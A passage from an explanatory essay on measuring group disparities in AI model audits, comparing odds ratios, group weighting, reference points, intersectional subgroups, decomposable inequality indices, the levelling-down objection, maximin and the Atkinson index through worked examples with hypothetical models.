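An odds ratio is another way to satisfy complementarity. The odds of a favourable output are the chance of getting it divided by the chance of not getting it, and the odds ratio compares two groups:

odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)]

Under A, the best-treated group has odds of 90 to 10, or 9, and the worst-treated group has odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33, so the odds ratio is 3.9. Under C, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, so the odds ratio is 2.25. Counting rejections inverts each ratio but doesn't change how far it is from equality, so C is more equal either way. Houweling and colleagues add that the odds ratio has no upper limit at any overall level. Its logarithm is the difference in log-odds between two groups, the unit of the discrimination scores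 in DiscrimEval.

Houweling and colleagues warn that readers outside research find odds ratios hard to interpret and may mistake them for ratios of rates. A reader who sees 3.9 for model A could easily think the best-treated group is 3.9 times as likely to get approval, when it is only 1.3 times as likely. Popham notes that the two ratios agree only when the outcome is rare.

Popham also mentions non-collapsibility, a less familiar problem that affects audits that pool several tasks. Suppose a model approves 90 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another for junior jobs, and 50 and 10 per cent for senior jobs. The odds ratio is 9 for both kinds of job. If each group splits its applications equally between junior and senior jobs, the overall approval rates are 70 and 30 per cent, and the odds ratio drops to 5.4, although the model's behaviour has not changed. The difference in approval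 rates is 40 percentage points for junior jobs, for senior jobs and overall.

The odds ratio between the best- and worst-treated groups is the same for A and B, as are the gap and the impact ratio. An auditor could instead use the standard deviation of all the groups' log-odds, which differs between the two models but is even harder to explain to a buyer.

### How the choice of measure affects readers

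Showing only a difference or only a ratio can change what people conclude from the same data. In *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, Harper, King and Young (2013) showed 40 students the death rates of two populations before and after an invented health programme, and asked whether inequality had increased, decreased or stayed the same. The students answered again after seeing an extra graph. Half saw a graph of the difference between the rates, and the other half saw a graph of the ratio.

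In some scenarios the difference between death rates fell while the ratio rose. When students saw only the death rates in these scenarios, about a third of the answers in each half of the group were that inequality had increased. One half then saw an extra graph of the ratio, and the other half saw one of the difference. The share answering that inequality had increased was then 70 per cent among students who saw the ratio and 25 per cent among those who saw the difference. When the difference and the ratio moved in the same direction, the choice of graph had no detectable effect.

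The effect was large, at 45 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 29 to 61), although the sample was small and the diseases were fictional. The students could still see the original death rates beside the extra graph. A single disparity statistic may therefore sway readers even when the group rates are printed next to it.

Before they saw either extra graph, the students leaned towards the absolute view. When the difference fell and the ratio rose, nearly 60 per cent of their answers were that inequality had decreased. Amiel and Cowell's students, who judged lists of incomes, had leaned towards scale invariance. People may apply different standards to deaths and to money, so an auditor can't assume that readers will share one intuition about approvals, errors and refusals. Harper, King and Young recommend reporting both an absolute and a relative measure where possible. An auditor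 who reports a relative measure for a model's approval rates should also state whether it counts approvals or rejections.

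## Weighting the groups and separating inequality between them from inequality within them

Models A to D each serve four groups of equal size, so weighting every group equally gave the same results as weighting every person equally. Real groups differ in size. A chatbot may have a hundred times as many users in one language as in another, and an auditor has to decide whether the larger group should count a hundred times as much. The auditor also has to choose what to compare each group with and how finely to divide people into groups. Each of these choices can change the bias score of the same model.

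### How much each group counts

An auditor can give each group a weight, wₖ, with the weights adding up to 1:

weighted average ȳ = Σ wₖyₖ

weighted standard deviation = √[Σ wₖ(yₖ − ȳ)²]

The formulas used so far give each group an equal weight of 1/K. Population weights instead set wₖ to the group's share of all the people concerned. Suppose the group with a 70 per cent approval rate under model A makes up 1 per cent of users and the other three groups make up 33 per cent each. Switching from equal to population weights raises the average from 80 to 83.2 per cent and lowers the standard deviation from 7.1 to 4.9 points. The worst-treated group's share of the variance falls from half to 7 per cent. The gap, the impact ratio and the lowest group rate have no weights, so a tiny group can determine them.

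If model A rejected everyone in the small group, its weighted standard deviation would rise to 9.5 points, still below the 10 points for model B with four equal groups. With equal weights, model A's standard deviation would be 36.3 points.

The moral question is whether groups or individuals are owed equal treatment. Harper and colleagues compare the choice to the US Congress, where the Senate gives states equal weight and the House gives individuals equal weight. Someone who thinks equality between racial groups matters has no obvious reason to care less about a small group. But it is people who suffer from inequality, not groups as such, and weighting counties equally counts each of the 20,000 residents of Lamoille County, Vermont, 500 times as much as each of the 10 million residents of Los Angeles County. Harper and colleagues endorse neither view but want researchers to state which one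 they have adopted.

Economists who study inequality between ethnic or religious groups, which they call horizontal inequality, mostly favour population weights. *Monitoring and measuring horizontal inequalities* (Stewart, Brown and Mancini, 2010) argues that a disparity affecting many people differs from one affecting few, and recommends population-weighted versions of the coefficient of variation, the Gini coefficient and the Theil index. *Why Horizontal Inequalities Matter* (Stewart, Brown and Mancini, 2005) adds a political argument, citing Posner's finding that the Chewa and Tumbuka peoples mobilised politically in Malawi, where they form a large part of the population, but not in Zambia, where they form a small part.

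Speicher and colleagues also use population weights and find it odd that earlier fairness measures ignored group sizes, which affect the measurement of accuracy. Lum and colleagues give every group equal weight in their variance. They warn that auditors who drop small groups may further marginalise already marginalised people. Population weighting comes close to dropping a group when its weight is only 1 per cent.

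Equal weights seem better for a test of discrimination, because marking down Black women's names is wrong however many Black women apply. Population weights are better for estimating the total unequal treatment a model's users experience. An auditor can also choose weights in between. Liu, Do and colleagues (2023) point out in *Group fairness without demographics using social networks* that individuals can be reweighted so that members of small groups count for more. For example, weighting model A's groups by the square root of their size gives a standard deviation of 5.5 points, though it is hard to justify the square root as the right compromise.

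Population weights also have to come from outside a matched set, which contains the same number of copies for every group. They could be based on a company's users, a country's residents or the applicants for a particular job. If they are based on users, a group's weight may fall because people abandon a service that treats them badly. Suppose model A's worst-treated group starts at 10 per cent of users, with 30 per cent in each of the other groups, and shrinks to 1 per cent as its members leave. The weighted standard deviation falls from 6.0 to 4.9 points even though no group's rate has changed.

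The choice of weights can reverse a trend. Between 1970 and 2000, the ratio of White to Black incomes in South Africa fell, and so did the population-weighted coefficient of variation across racial groups, but the unweighted version rose from 1975. Stewart and colleagues traced the rise to the unweighted formula, which weighted the average income by group size but not the distances from it. Black South Africans, the poorest group, became a larger share of the population and held the average down, so all four groups' incomes grew faster than the average. For model A with the 1 per cent group, mixing weights in this way gives a standard deviation of 7.8 points, higher than either set of weights gives when used consistently.

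Another reversal is harder to interpret. Harper and colleagues measured inequality in life expectancy across more than 3,000 US counties in 1969–1973 and 1999–2003. Between the two periods, an unweighted index rose by 21 per cent and a population-weighted one fell by 10 per cent. The weights may not explain the whole difference, because the unweighted index measured distances from the county with the highest life expectancy, while the weighted one used logarithms and measured from the national average. The highest county figure rose from 85.0 to 96.1 years, which looks like chance in a county with few deaths. If an index weights counties equally and compares them with the highest one, a single tiny county can shift the national result.

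Speicher and colleagues illustrate the effect of group size with an example in which size matters only through its effect on the average. Of the people with a negative true label, 70 per cent belong to one group and 30 per cent to another. One classifier has false positive rates of 80 per cent for the larger group and 60 per cent for the smaller, and a second classifier has the reverse. The gap is 20 points for both, but the generalised entropy index with α = 2 is 0.06 for the first and 0.04 for the second. The weighted variance is the same for both, because with two groups it is w₁w₂ times the squared difference, whichever group does better. The index differs only because it divides by the square of the average share of correct negatives, which is 26 per cent for the first classifier and 34 per cent for the second. If an auditor enters false positives instead of correct negatives, the order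 reverses, and the index is 0.008 for the first and 0.010 for the second.

### What each group is compared with

The standard deviation measures distance from the average, but an auditor can instead measure distance from the best-treated group, the largest group or a fixed target. The table gives the average distance, in percentage points, for the four models, with the groups weighted equally.

| Model | From the best group | From the average | From a target of 90% |
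|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 2.5 | 75 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The average distance from the best group is the highest rate minus the average rate. Models A and B therefore tie, although B has two groups at the bottom and A has one. Measuring from the target instead makes C by far the worst model and D worse than A, because distance from a fixed target depends on how well a model serves everyone as well as how equally it serves them.

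Harper and colleagues show how the choice of reference point can affect a trend, using four imaginary groups with smoking rates of 50, 40, 30 and 10 per cent. The third group's rate then rises to 40. They measure inequality as the average distance from the reference point, divided by the rate at that point. Inequality rises by 11 per cent if the reference point is the group that smokes least, but falls by 7 per cent if it is the average. The fall comes entirely from dividing by a higher average, 35 per cent instead of 32.5, because the average distance is 12.5 points both before and after. Harper and colleagues attribute the fall to the two groups with the highest rates being closer to the average, but the other two groups are further from it by the same amount. An auditor working in percentage points would find no change when measuring from the average, and a rise from 22.5 to 25 points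 when measuring from the best group.

Harper and colleagues argue that measuring disparities from the average suits income, which a government can redistribute, but not health, because hardly anyone would want to make healthy people ill to bring them closer to the average. By the same reasoning, the average suits a fixed number of interviews, which can also be redistributed, while the best group's rate suits accuracy, because it shows what the model can already do. However, that rate is easy to misjudge if the group is small, and the best group may differ between models.

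When groups are weighted by population, the average is often close to the largest group's rate. Suppose 97 per cent of users belong to a group with a rate of 90 per cent, and three groups of 1 per cent each have rates of 80, 80 and 70 per cent. The average is 89.6 per cent, and the weighted standard deviation is only 2.4 points. Stewart and colleagues accept that one very large group will lower measured inequality, because this reflects the society they are measuring.

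Using the majority as the reference point also makes its treatment the norm. This is a strange choice if the majority is the disadvantaged group, as in South Africa, where people who are not White make up about 80 per cent of the population and have much lower incomes on average. Harper and colleagues mention the most socially advantaged group as an alternative, which would put more emphasis on social equality and less on the outcome.

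A target works only where people agree on what it should be. It can be 100 per cent for accuracy and zero for refusals of harmless requests. The approval rate for job applications has no such target, because the right rate depends on the vacancies and the applicants. Targets are also useful in public policy. Deere, Kanbur and Stewart (2018) note that under the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, a country has not attained a goal until all its significant groups have.

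### How finely to divide people

Everyone belongs to many groups, and an auditor can't compare them all. Deere and colleagues recommend using the distinctions that people in a society feel, both in how they see themselves and in how they see others. Age and gender matter everywhere, but race, religion, caste and region matter more in some places than in others. Even for a well-known group, it can be unclear who belongs. In a survey of Roma people in Eastern Europe, 91 per cent said they felt Roma, but only 48 per cent had declared it in the census. Stewart and colleagues suggest trying several definitions to see whether the result holds. Indigenous people in Guatemala, for example, can be defined by language or by self-description, and they rank last on almost every measure under either definition.

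Comparing groups by one characteristic can hide a disparity that appears when an auditor combines two. Suppose models A and B serve equal numbers of White men, White women, Black men and Black women. Model B's rates of 90, 90, 70 and 70 per cent could apply to these groups in different orders.

| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap across all four |
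|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| B, one arrangement | 90 | 90 | 70 | 70 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| B, another arrangement | 90 | 70 | 70 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

In the last row, White people and Black people both have an average rate of 80 per cent, and so do men and women. An auditor who checks race and sex separately would find no disparity, yet White women and Black men have rates 20 percentage points below those of White men and Black women. A regression with one term for race and another for sex would not show this difference either, unless it also had an interaction term for the combination of race and sex.

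Under model A, the separate checks for race and sex each find a gap of 10 points, but Black women face both disadvantages and are 20 points behind White men. The variance across the four groups is 50, of which 25 comes from race and 25 from sex. For model B the variance is 100, and all of it comes from race in one arrangement and from the interaction between race and sex in the other. The standard deviation of the four rates is 10 points in both arrangements because it satisfies anonymity, meaning that it doesn't depend on which group has which rate. The auditor therefore has to look at the group rates to tell the two arrangements apart.

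Dividing groups further can never shrink the gap between the highest and lowest group rates. A group's rate is an average of its parts' rates, so at least one part has a rate at least as high as the group's, and at least one has a rate at least as low. Speicher and colleagues prove a similar result for decomposable indices with population weights, showing that the inequality between groups is at least as large for race and sex combined as for race alone.

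The unweighted standard deviation has no such guarantee. Two groups of equal size with rates of 90 and 50 per cent have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the auditor divides the better-off group into three equal parts with rates of 90 per cent each, the unweighted standard deviation falls to 17.3 points. With population weights it stays at 20. Population weights therefore stop an auditor from making a disparity look smaller by subdividing the groups that do well, which is a good practical reason to use them when the list of groups is open to dispute.

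The number of groups grows quickly as characteristics are combined, and DiscrimEval's combinations of age, gender and race make 135. In data about real people, many combinations are nearly empty. Lum and colleagues found that in Adult, a widely used census dataset with tens of thousands of people, some groups defined by race and gender had fewer than 50 members, and many defined by race and ten-year age band had only one. Small groups are less of a problem for a language model auditor, who can write as many prompts as needed for each combination, but more groups still mean a wider gap by chance alone. It seems sensible to choose the combinations in advance, based on known patterns of discrimination, and to report results for each characteristic on its own as well.

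### Separating the two parts

Taken to its limit, division puts every person in a separate group, and inequality between groups becomes inequality between individuals. A decomposable index connects these two levels, because its total for individuals is the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. For the generalised entropy index, if Eₖ is the index calculated among the members of group k and wₖ is the group's share of the population, the parts are

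within groups = Σ wₖ(yₖ ÷ ȳ)^α Eₖ

between groups = Σ wₖ[(yₖ ÷ ȳ)^α − 1] ÷ (α(α − 1))

The weights have to be population weights, because the index for individuals counts each person once.

The derivation is short when α = 2. Let bᵢ be the benefit that person i receives and n the number of people. The average of the squared benefits minus the square of the average is the variance, so

total = (1/2n) Σ [(bᵢ ÷ ȳ)² − 1] = variance ÷ (2ȳ²)

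A person's distance from the overall average has two components:

bᵢ − ȳ = (bᵢ − yₖ) + (yₖ − ȳ)

Squaring this gives the square of each component plus a cross term, 2(bᵢ − yₖ)(yₖ − ȳ). The distance yₖ − ȳ is the same for everyone in a group, and the distances bᵢ − yₖ add up to zero within the group, so the cross terms cancel. If vₖ is the variance within group k, what remains is

variance = Σ wₖvₖ + Σ wₖ(yₖ − ȳ)²

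Dividing both sums by 2ȳ² gives the within-group and between-group parts of the index. Statisticians know this result as the law of total variance.

For yes-or-no decisions, each person's benefit is 1 or 0, so the variance within a group with rate yₖ is yₖ(1 − yₖ). The four models then have the following values.

| Model | Total inequality | Within groups | Between groups | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
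| A | 0.125 | 0.121 | 0.0039 | 3.1% |
| B | 0.125 | 0.117 | 0.0078 | 6.3% |
| C | 2.833 | 2.806 | 0.0278 | 1.0% |
| D | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0 | 0% |

Model A's average is 0.80 and its overall variance is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, so its total inequality is 0.16 ÷ 1.28 = 0.125. The variance of its group rates is 0.005, so the between-group part is 0.005 ÷ 1.28 = 0.0039, or about 3 per cent of the total.

The total for individuals is the same for A and B because, when every outcome is a yes or a no, it depends only on the average, which A and B share. It is higher for D than for A, even though D treats all its groups alike, because a larger share of D's outcomes are no. An auditor who reported only this total would learn nothing about group bias.

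### Indices that do not separate cleanly

Speicher and colleagues chose the generalised entropy family partly because of a theorem that the economist Anthony Shorrocks published in 1980. By this theorem, it is the only decomposable family among smooth indices that satisfy scale invariance and replication invariance. According to *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, researchers mostly use the versions with α = 0, 1 and 2.

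The versions with logarithms can cause problems in an audit of yes-or-no decisions, because everyone who gets a no has a benefit of 0. At α = 0 the index is the average of ln(ȳ ÷ bᵢ), which is undefined if anyone's benefit is 0. At α = 1 it is the average of (bᵢ ÷ ȳ) ln(bᵢ ÷ ȳ), which still works because 0 × ln 0 is treated as 0, although a program that calculates the logarithm directly may return an error. The share also depends on α, and for model A it is 1.8 per cent at α = 1 and 3.1 per cent at α = 2.

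The Gini coefficient has a different problem. When the groups' values overlap, its between-group and within-group parts do not add up to the total. Suppose a chatbot gives four users answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, so the Gini coefficient is 0.25. If one group received the two short answers and the other received the two long ones, the between-group part is 0.20 and the within-group part is 0.05, which together equal the total. If one group received 100 and 300 words and the other received 200 and 400, each part is 0.10, and 0.05 is left over. Stewart and colleagues report an interpretation of this remainder as a sign of how isolated the groups are from each other in the distribution, but an auditor still cannot divide the total into just two parts. The problem does not affect a Gini coefficient calculated from group rates alone.

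### Why the between-group share is small

Each member of model A's best-treated group has a 90 per cent chance of approval, but a yes-or-no decision gives that person either everything or nothing. The resulting inequality between individuals is so large that differences of 10 or 20 points between groups account for little of the total. If two groups of equal size have approval rates of 60 and 40 per cent, the between-group share is only 4 per cent. The share can reach 100 per cent only if the model always approves some groups and always rejects the others.

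The between-group share of inequality can change greatly depending on which outcome the auditor records. Suppose model A gives every member of a group the same probability of a yes. If the auditor records these probabilities, nobody differs from the rest of their group, so the between-group share is 100 per cent. If the auditor instead records yes-or-no answers drawn at random with those probabilities, the share drops to about 3 per cent, although the model's treatment of the groups has not changed.

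*Re-Interpreting Sub-Group Inequality Decompositions* (Elbers, Lanjouw and colleagues, 2005) makes the same point about income with an imaginary society of serfs and landlords. At first, all serfs have the same low income and all landlords have the same high income. Then luck makes some people in each class slightly richer and others slightly poorer, but every serf is still poorer than every landlord. The between-group share of inequality falls, yet it is hard to argue that opportunities have become more equal.

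Economists have nevertheless treated a small share as evidence that differences between groups matter less. In the 1970s, differences between ethnic groups accounted for 15 per cent of income inequality in Malaysia, and Sudhir Anand concluded that government policy should concentrate on inequality within the groups. Ravi Kanbur objected that this reasoning makes it easy to neglect differences between groups, which can threaten social stability once they pass a certain level, even if their share of total inequality is low. Stewart and colleagues call the share "highly misleading" as a measure of how severe group inequality is, because it falls whenever inequality within groups rises.

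Elbers and colleagues trace part of the problem to comparing inequality between groups with total inequality, which is the between-group inequality there would be if every household were a separate group. Race accounts for 8 per cent of income inequality in the United States, 16 per cent in Brazil and 38 per cent in South Africa. These figures are based on five, four and three racial groups respectively, and people who are not White make up 28, 50 and 80 per cent of the populations. The percentages could therefore differ largely because of the sizes of the groups rather than the incomes of their members.

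Their remedy is to divide by the largest between-group inequality possible with the same incomes and groups. To find it, a researcher gives the lowest incomes to the group with the lowest average, the next lowest to the next group, and so on. This raises South Africa's share from 38 per cent to more than half, and Panama's from 17 to 36 per cent. Brazil's rises only from 16 to 20 per cent.

The remedy makes little difference for yes-or-no decisions. Given model A's average, the most unequal rates possible are 100, 100, 100 and 20 per cent, which have a variance of 0.12. The actual variance is 0.005, so A's share rises only from 3.1 to 4.2 per cent. The share is low mainly because each outcome is all or nothing, not because of the number of groups.

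The between-group share is an even worse guide to severity when groups are small. If model A rejected every member of the group that makes up 1 per cent of users, the share would be about 6 per cent. An auditor who judged importance by that figure would overlook the group's total exclusion.

For yes-or-no decisions, the share is the square of the normalised standard deviation, which was 0.18 for model A, so the share can validly be used to compare models that face the same groups. A low share does not prove that group bias is minor.

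### Reducing one part and raising the other

Speicher and colleagues wanted a decomposable index to test their suspicion that developers who equalised groups might be making treatment within them less equal. They used the Adult dataset and data on 5,786 criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica had collected to study COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They scored benefits with their individual-level formula, so total inequality was zero when every prediction was correct.

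For one standard classifier on the COMPAS data, total inequality reached almost 0.6 as the researchers varied the threshold for a favourable prediction, but inequality between groups never exceeded about 0.01. The between-group share grew when they divided defendants by combinations of gender, race and age. Three kinds of classifier had similar accuracy, between 65 and 67 per cent, and similar total inequality, but one, a random forest, had a noticeably smaller between-group share for some groupings.

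In the main experiment, Speicher and colleagues applied a constraint that makes a classifier treat White and non-White defendants more alike in one kind of error, wrongly predicting that someone will reoffend. They tightened it in steps of 5 per cent, from no constraint to the strictest one. As inequality between the groups fell, inequality among White defendants rose almost continuously. Total inequality also rose between 80 and 60 per cent of the original tolerance.

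They also prove that such a conflict must sometimes occur. At a given level of accuracy, some classifier has the lowest total inequality. If another classifier at that level has less inequality between groups, its total can't be lower, so its inequality within groups must be higher by at least the same amount. The proof only covers comparisons with the classifier that has the lowest total, so it doesn't imply that equalising groups will make an ordinary classifier worse. The experiment shows that it can, but it tested one method on one dataset, and the effect appeared only for some settings of the constraint.

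Lum and colleagues reply that measures of inequality among individuals "address a different problem", and that differences between demographic groups matter in themselves. Evidence from economics supports measuring the two separately. Stewart and colleagues measured inequality in years of schooling across 88 religiously diverse districts of Indonesia in 1990 and 1995. The three group statistics they recommend had correlations of 0.91 to 0.95 with one another, but only 0.36 to 0.54 with inequality among individuals, too low for a researcher to estimate one kind of inequality from the other.

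Within-group inequality is also hard to interpret when a language model makes the decisions. A hiring model should approve strong candidates and reject weak ones, and this creates inequality within every group that nobody needs to remove. Speicher and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each decision with the correct one, but many tasks in language model audits have no correct answer. On those tasks, a rise in within-group inequality could mean that the model had become more arbitrary or better at telling candidates apart.

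Differences within groups can still matter for group fairness, because two groups may have the same average but very different distributions. Suppose every candidate in one group scores 60 out of 100, while in another group half score 90 and half score 30. Both groups average 60. If an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70, half of the second group gets an interview and nobody in the first group does. If the cut-off is 50, everyone in the first group gets an interview, but still only half of the second group does.

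For this reason, Stewart and colleagues recommend comparing groups at several points of their distributions, such as the lowest fifth of each group and the highest fifth. An auditor with numerical scores can do this easily, or can calculate the share of each group above the cut-off that an employer will use.

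## Deciding whether a model's overall level should count

Model A has success rates of 90, 80, 80 and 70 per cent across four groups, while model D has a rate of 70 per cent for every group. A developer who replaced A with D would cut the gap from 20 points to zero without helping anybody. By every measure of dispersion, this would be an improvement.

Whether that matters depends on what the rates measure. If an employer has a fixed number of interviews to offer, the average rate can't fall in this way. A higher rate also isn't always better for a group. For example, a loan approval harms an applicant who can't repay (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023, *Unification, Extension, and Interpretation of Group Fairness Metrics for ML-Based Decision-Making*). But if the rates are shares of correct answers, A is better for three groups and no worse for the fourth.

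### The levelling-down objection

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, set out the philosophical version of this problem, which he called the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in at least one way, however it is done. Blinding everyone who can see would remove the inequality between the sighted and the blind, but many people can't believe that this would be better in any way.

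Egalitarians usually reply that equality can matter without being all that matters. Parfit compares three outcomes for a population. In one, everyone is at 150 on some scale of wellbeing. In another, half are at 199 and half at 200, and in the last, half are at 101 and half at 200. Someone who cares only about equality thinks 150 for everyone is the best outcome, and someone who cares only about the total thinks it is the worst. Most people who care about both would rank it in the middle, because they would not accept an average loss of 49.5 to remove a difference of 1, but would accept an average loss of 0.5 to remove a difference of 99.

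Parfit (2012) did not think this reply was enough. People who give it still have to accept that D is better than A in one respect, and he held that we should reject a theory that makes implausible claims about what makes outcomes better, even if its overall verdicts are sensible. Temkin's essay *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that egalitarians can resist the objection. The objection depends on the assumption that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone, and an egalitarian can deny this. Many people, for example, think it is bad when a criminal keeps the profits of a crime, even if taking them away would benefit nobody.

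An auditor does not need to settle this dispute, because both sides can agree that A is better than D overall. They disagree only about whether D is better in any respect. A measure of dispersion may therefore describe a real merit of a model, but on its own it is a poor basis for choosing between models.

The best argument for D appeals to discrimination rather than inequality. Parfit separates people who think inequality is bad from those who object only to how it came about, for example because someone distributed a good unfairly. In a matched set, A treats identical people differently because of their names, and a company chose to deploy it. Someone who thinks this wrongs the group with the lowest rate may prefer D, which gives worse service but wrongs nobody in this way. But Parfit points out that someone with this kind of view can, without contradiction, want to remove an inequality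 only when doing so helps the people who are worse off.

### How developers level down

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that levelling down is a common result of standard methods for making classifiers fair. In their example, a system predicts who will develop lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among White patients. Its developer starts by flagging more of the Black patients whose risk is uncertain, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Eventually, flagging any more would reduce accuracy too much. The developer can close the remaining gap by flagging fewer White patients, but this misses more cancers among White patients without finding any more among Black patients.

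Parity requires groups to have equal rates but doesn't specify how high those rates should be. A classifier can satisfy it by approving everyone or by approving nobody. Developers usually choose the most accurate classifier that meets the condition. They lose the least accuracy by changing the most uncertain decisions in both groups, which raises the lower rate and reduces the higher one.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the Fairlearn toolkit's introductory example on the Adult census data, with slightly more complex classifiers, and enforced three kinds of parity in turn. Each time, the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's fell. The better-off group's loss might have been necessary for the other group's gain, so this did not yet prove levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues then replaced parity with a minimum rate that every group had to reach. Women's rate of favourable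 decisions could now rise to match men's without lowering men's. With a lower minimum, women got the same rate as under ordinary parity and men's rate still did not fall, so the men's loss under ordinary parity had been unnecessary.

The minimum usually lowered overall accuracy for the same degree of equality. It also makes sense only if favourable decisions are good for people. More than three-quarters of the people in the dataset have a negative true label, so a high minimum forces the classifier to give many of them a favourable decision by mistake.

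Mittelstadt and colleagues accept the use of parity measures to detect a problem, but object to using them to decide which model to deploy. They also accept that levelling down can sometimes be justified by its indirect effects. Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licences while a court considered whether same-sex couples could marry, and campaigners welcomed this as a temporary step towards including them. Jackson, Mississippi, closed all its public swimming pools when it was required to desegregate them. Both decisions reduced the gap in access to zero, but only Benton County was trying to extend the benefit.

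### Matching formulas to moral positions

Baumann and colleagues observe that all the standard criteria of group fairness are egalitarian, although philosophers have developed several other views of how to distribute benefits. Each view suggests a different formula. Lower numbers are better for the first two rows of the table and for the share of groups below a floor. Higher numbers are better for the rest.

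| What matters | Formula | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality alone | Standard deviation (points) | 7.1 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Complaints against every better-off group | Sum of the differences (points) | 60 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Having enough | Share of groups below 75% | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| The worst-off group | Lowest rate | 70 | 70 | 10 | 70 |
| Priority to worse-off groups | Geometric mean of the rates | 79.7 | 79.4 | 14.6 | 70.0 |
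| Equality and the overall level | Average × (1 − Gini) | 76.3 | 75.0 | 13.1 | 70.0 |
| The overall level alone | Average | 80 | 80 | 15 | 70 |

The second row uses Temkin's complaints of the worse off. His other comparisons also lead to familiar formulas. The largest complaint measured against the best-off group is the gap, and complaints measured against the average add up to half the sum of the absolute deviations. All of these are zero for D, so they measure how bad a model's inequality is without measuring how good the model is overall.

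According to sufficientarianism, inequality stops mattering once everyone reaches an acceptable level. An auditor can set a floor and count the groups below it. The count depends heavily on the floor. At 75 per cent, A has one group below and B has two, but at 85 per cent, A has three and B still has two. The average shortfall across the four groups is steadier in that it is lower for A at both floors. It is 1.25 points under A and 2.5 under B with a floor of 75, and 6.25 and 7.5 with a floor of 85. It also reflects how far below the floor a group is, whereas a count treats 74 per cent and 10 per cent alike.

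The floor has to be a fixed rate. If it is 80 per cent of the best group's rate, the floor for A is 72, and one group falls below it at 70. The developer could then put that group above the floor without helping anyone, by reducing the best group's rate from 90 to 87, which lowers the floor to 69.6.

### Judging a model by its worst-off group

The maximin rule is to choose the model whose lowest group rate is highest. It is associated with the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that inequalities were acceptable if they benefited the worst off. Models A, B and D tie under this rule. A natural extension breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest rates, then the third-lowest and so on, which puts A ahead of both B and D.

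Even with a tie-break, the rule keeps its most extreme feature, which is that a small gain for the worst-off group can outweigh much larger losses for the others. If D's rate rose to 71 per cent for every group, D would beat A, even though one group would be only 1 point better off than under A and the other three would be 9, 9 and 19 points worse off.

Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, recommend maximin for choosing between models that serve many languages. They re-examined published results and found that researchers usually chose the model with the best average over languages, without explaining why. In one benchmark of four models on nine tasks, XLM-R had the highest average on every task, but MMTE had the highest minimum across languages on three. Both models date from around 2019 and are long obsolete, but those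 three tasks illustrate when maximin is convincing.

| Task | XLM-R, average | XLM-R, lowest | MMTE, average | MMTE, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 72.6 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 43.1 |
| Recognising names | 65.4 | 1.3 | 58.3 | 3.9 |
| Answering questions | 65.1 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

For part-of-speech tagging, choosing MMTE lowers the average score by 0.3 points and raises the lowest score by 27. For name recognition, it lowers the average by 7 points and raises the lowest score from 1.3 to 3.9, but both models are useless in their worst language. MMTE ranks higher under maximin in both cases because the size of the losses in other languages doesn't affect the ranking.

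Choudhury and Deshpande support the rule with a theorem from economics. One of its premises is that narrowing the gap between two groups is an improvement if the worse-off group gains and stays behind the other. This premise is far more demanding than the similar transfer principle, because the gain and the loss need not be equal. For example, it counts a move from rates of 40 and 90 per cent to 41 and 42 per cent as an improvement. Accepting the premise therefore means accepting most of what is controversial about maximin.

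Another argument for favoring the model with the highest minimum score across languages is that a company may not know which languages its future users will speak. They might all speak a model's worst language, so the model with the highest minimum has the best guaranteed average user score. This is a good reason for caution, but most companies know enough about their users to rule out that extreme.

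A minimum also depends on a single result, which may be a fluke. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) scores models from 0 to 1 on how well they judge questions of justice in six languages. In one set of results, Qwen3.5-27B averages 0.77 but scores 0.13 in Hindi, while Mistral-7B averages 0.65 and never falls below 0.50. In a second set, Qwen3.5-27B scores 0.93 in Hindi and Mistral-7B scores 0.17. Changes that large suggest a problem with how the models handled the task rather than a stable lack of ability in Hindi. Choudhury and Deshpande sensibly recommend examining outlying languages before applying any rule.

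The group with the lowest rate in an audit may not be badly off in any other way. In the hiring task of *AgentFairBench*, White men's names came last in the few significant effects. Under maximin, the developer should therefore help White men first. But Rawls and Parfit were thinking about how people's lives go, not how one piece of software treats them. To prioritize people who are disadvantaged in society, an auditor has to weight the groups by their social position and so give up anonymity.

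### The Atkinson index

Parfit's alternative to equality was the priority view, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. Unlike maximin, it allows a large enough benefit to a better-off group to outweigh a small benefit to a worse-off group. Levelling down has nothing in its favour on this view, because it benefits nobody.

Economists express the view with a welfare function that rises more slowly as a group's rate increases. The one that Anthony Atkinson used in 1970 is

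W = (1/K) Σ u(yₖ)

u(y) = y^(1−ε) ÷ (1 − ε), or ln y when ε = 1

The parameter ε (epsilon) is called inequality aversion. An extra percentage point for a group with rate y adds welfare in proportion to y^(−ε). At ε = 0, a point adds the same welfare whichever group gains it. At ε = 1, it adds twice as much for a group at 40 per cent as for a group at 80, and at ε = 2 it adds four times as much.

Welfare has no natural unit, so Atkinson converted it back into the original one by asking what equal rate, given to every group, would produce the same welfare. Setting u(yₑ) = W and solving for yₑ gives the equivalent equal rate:

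yₑ = [(1/K) Σ yₖ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

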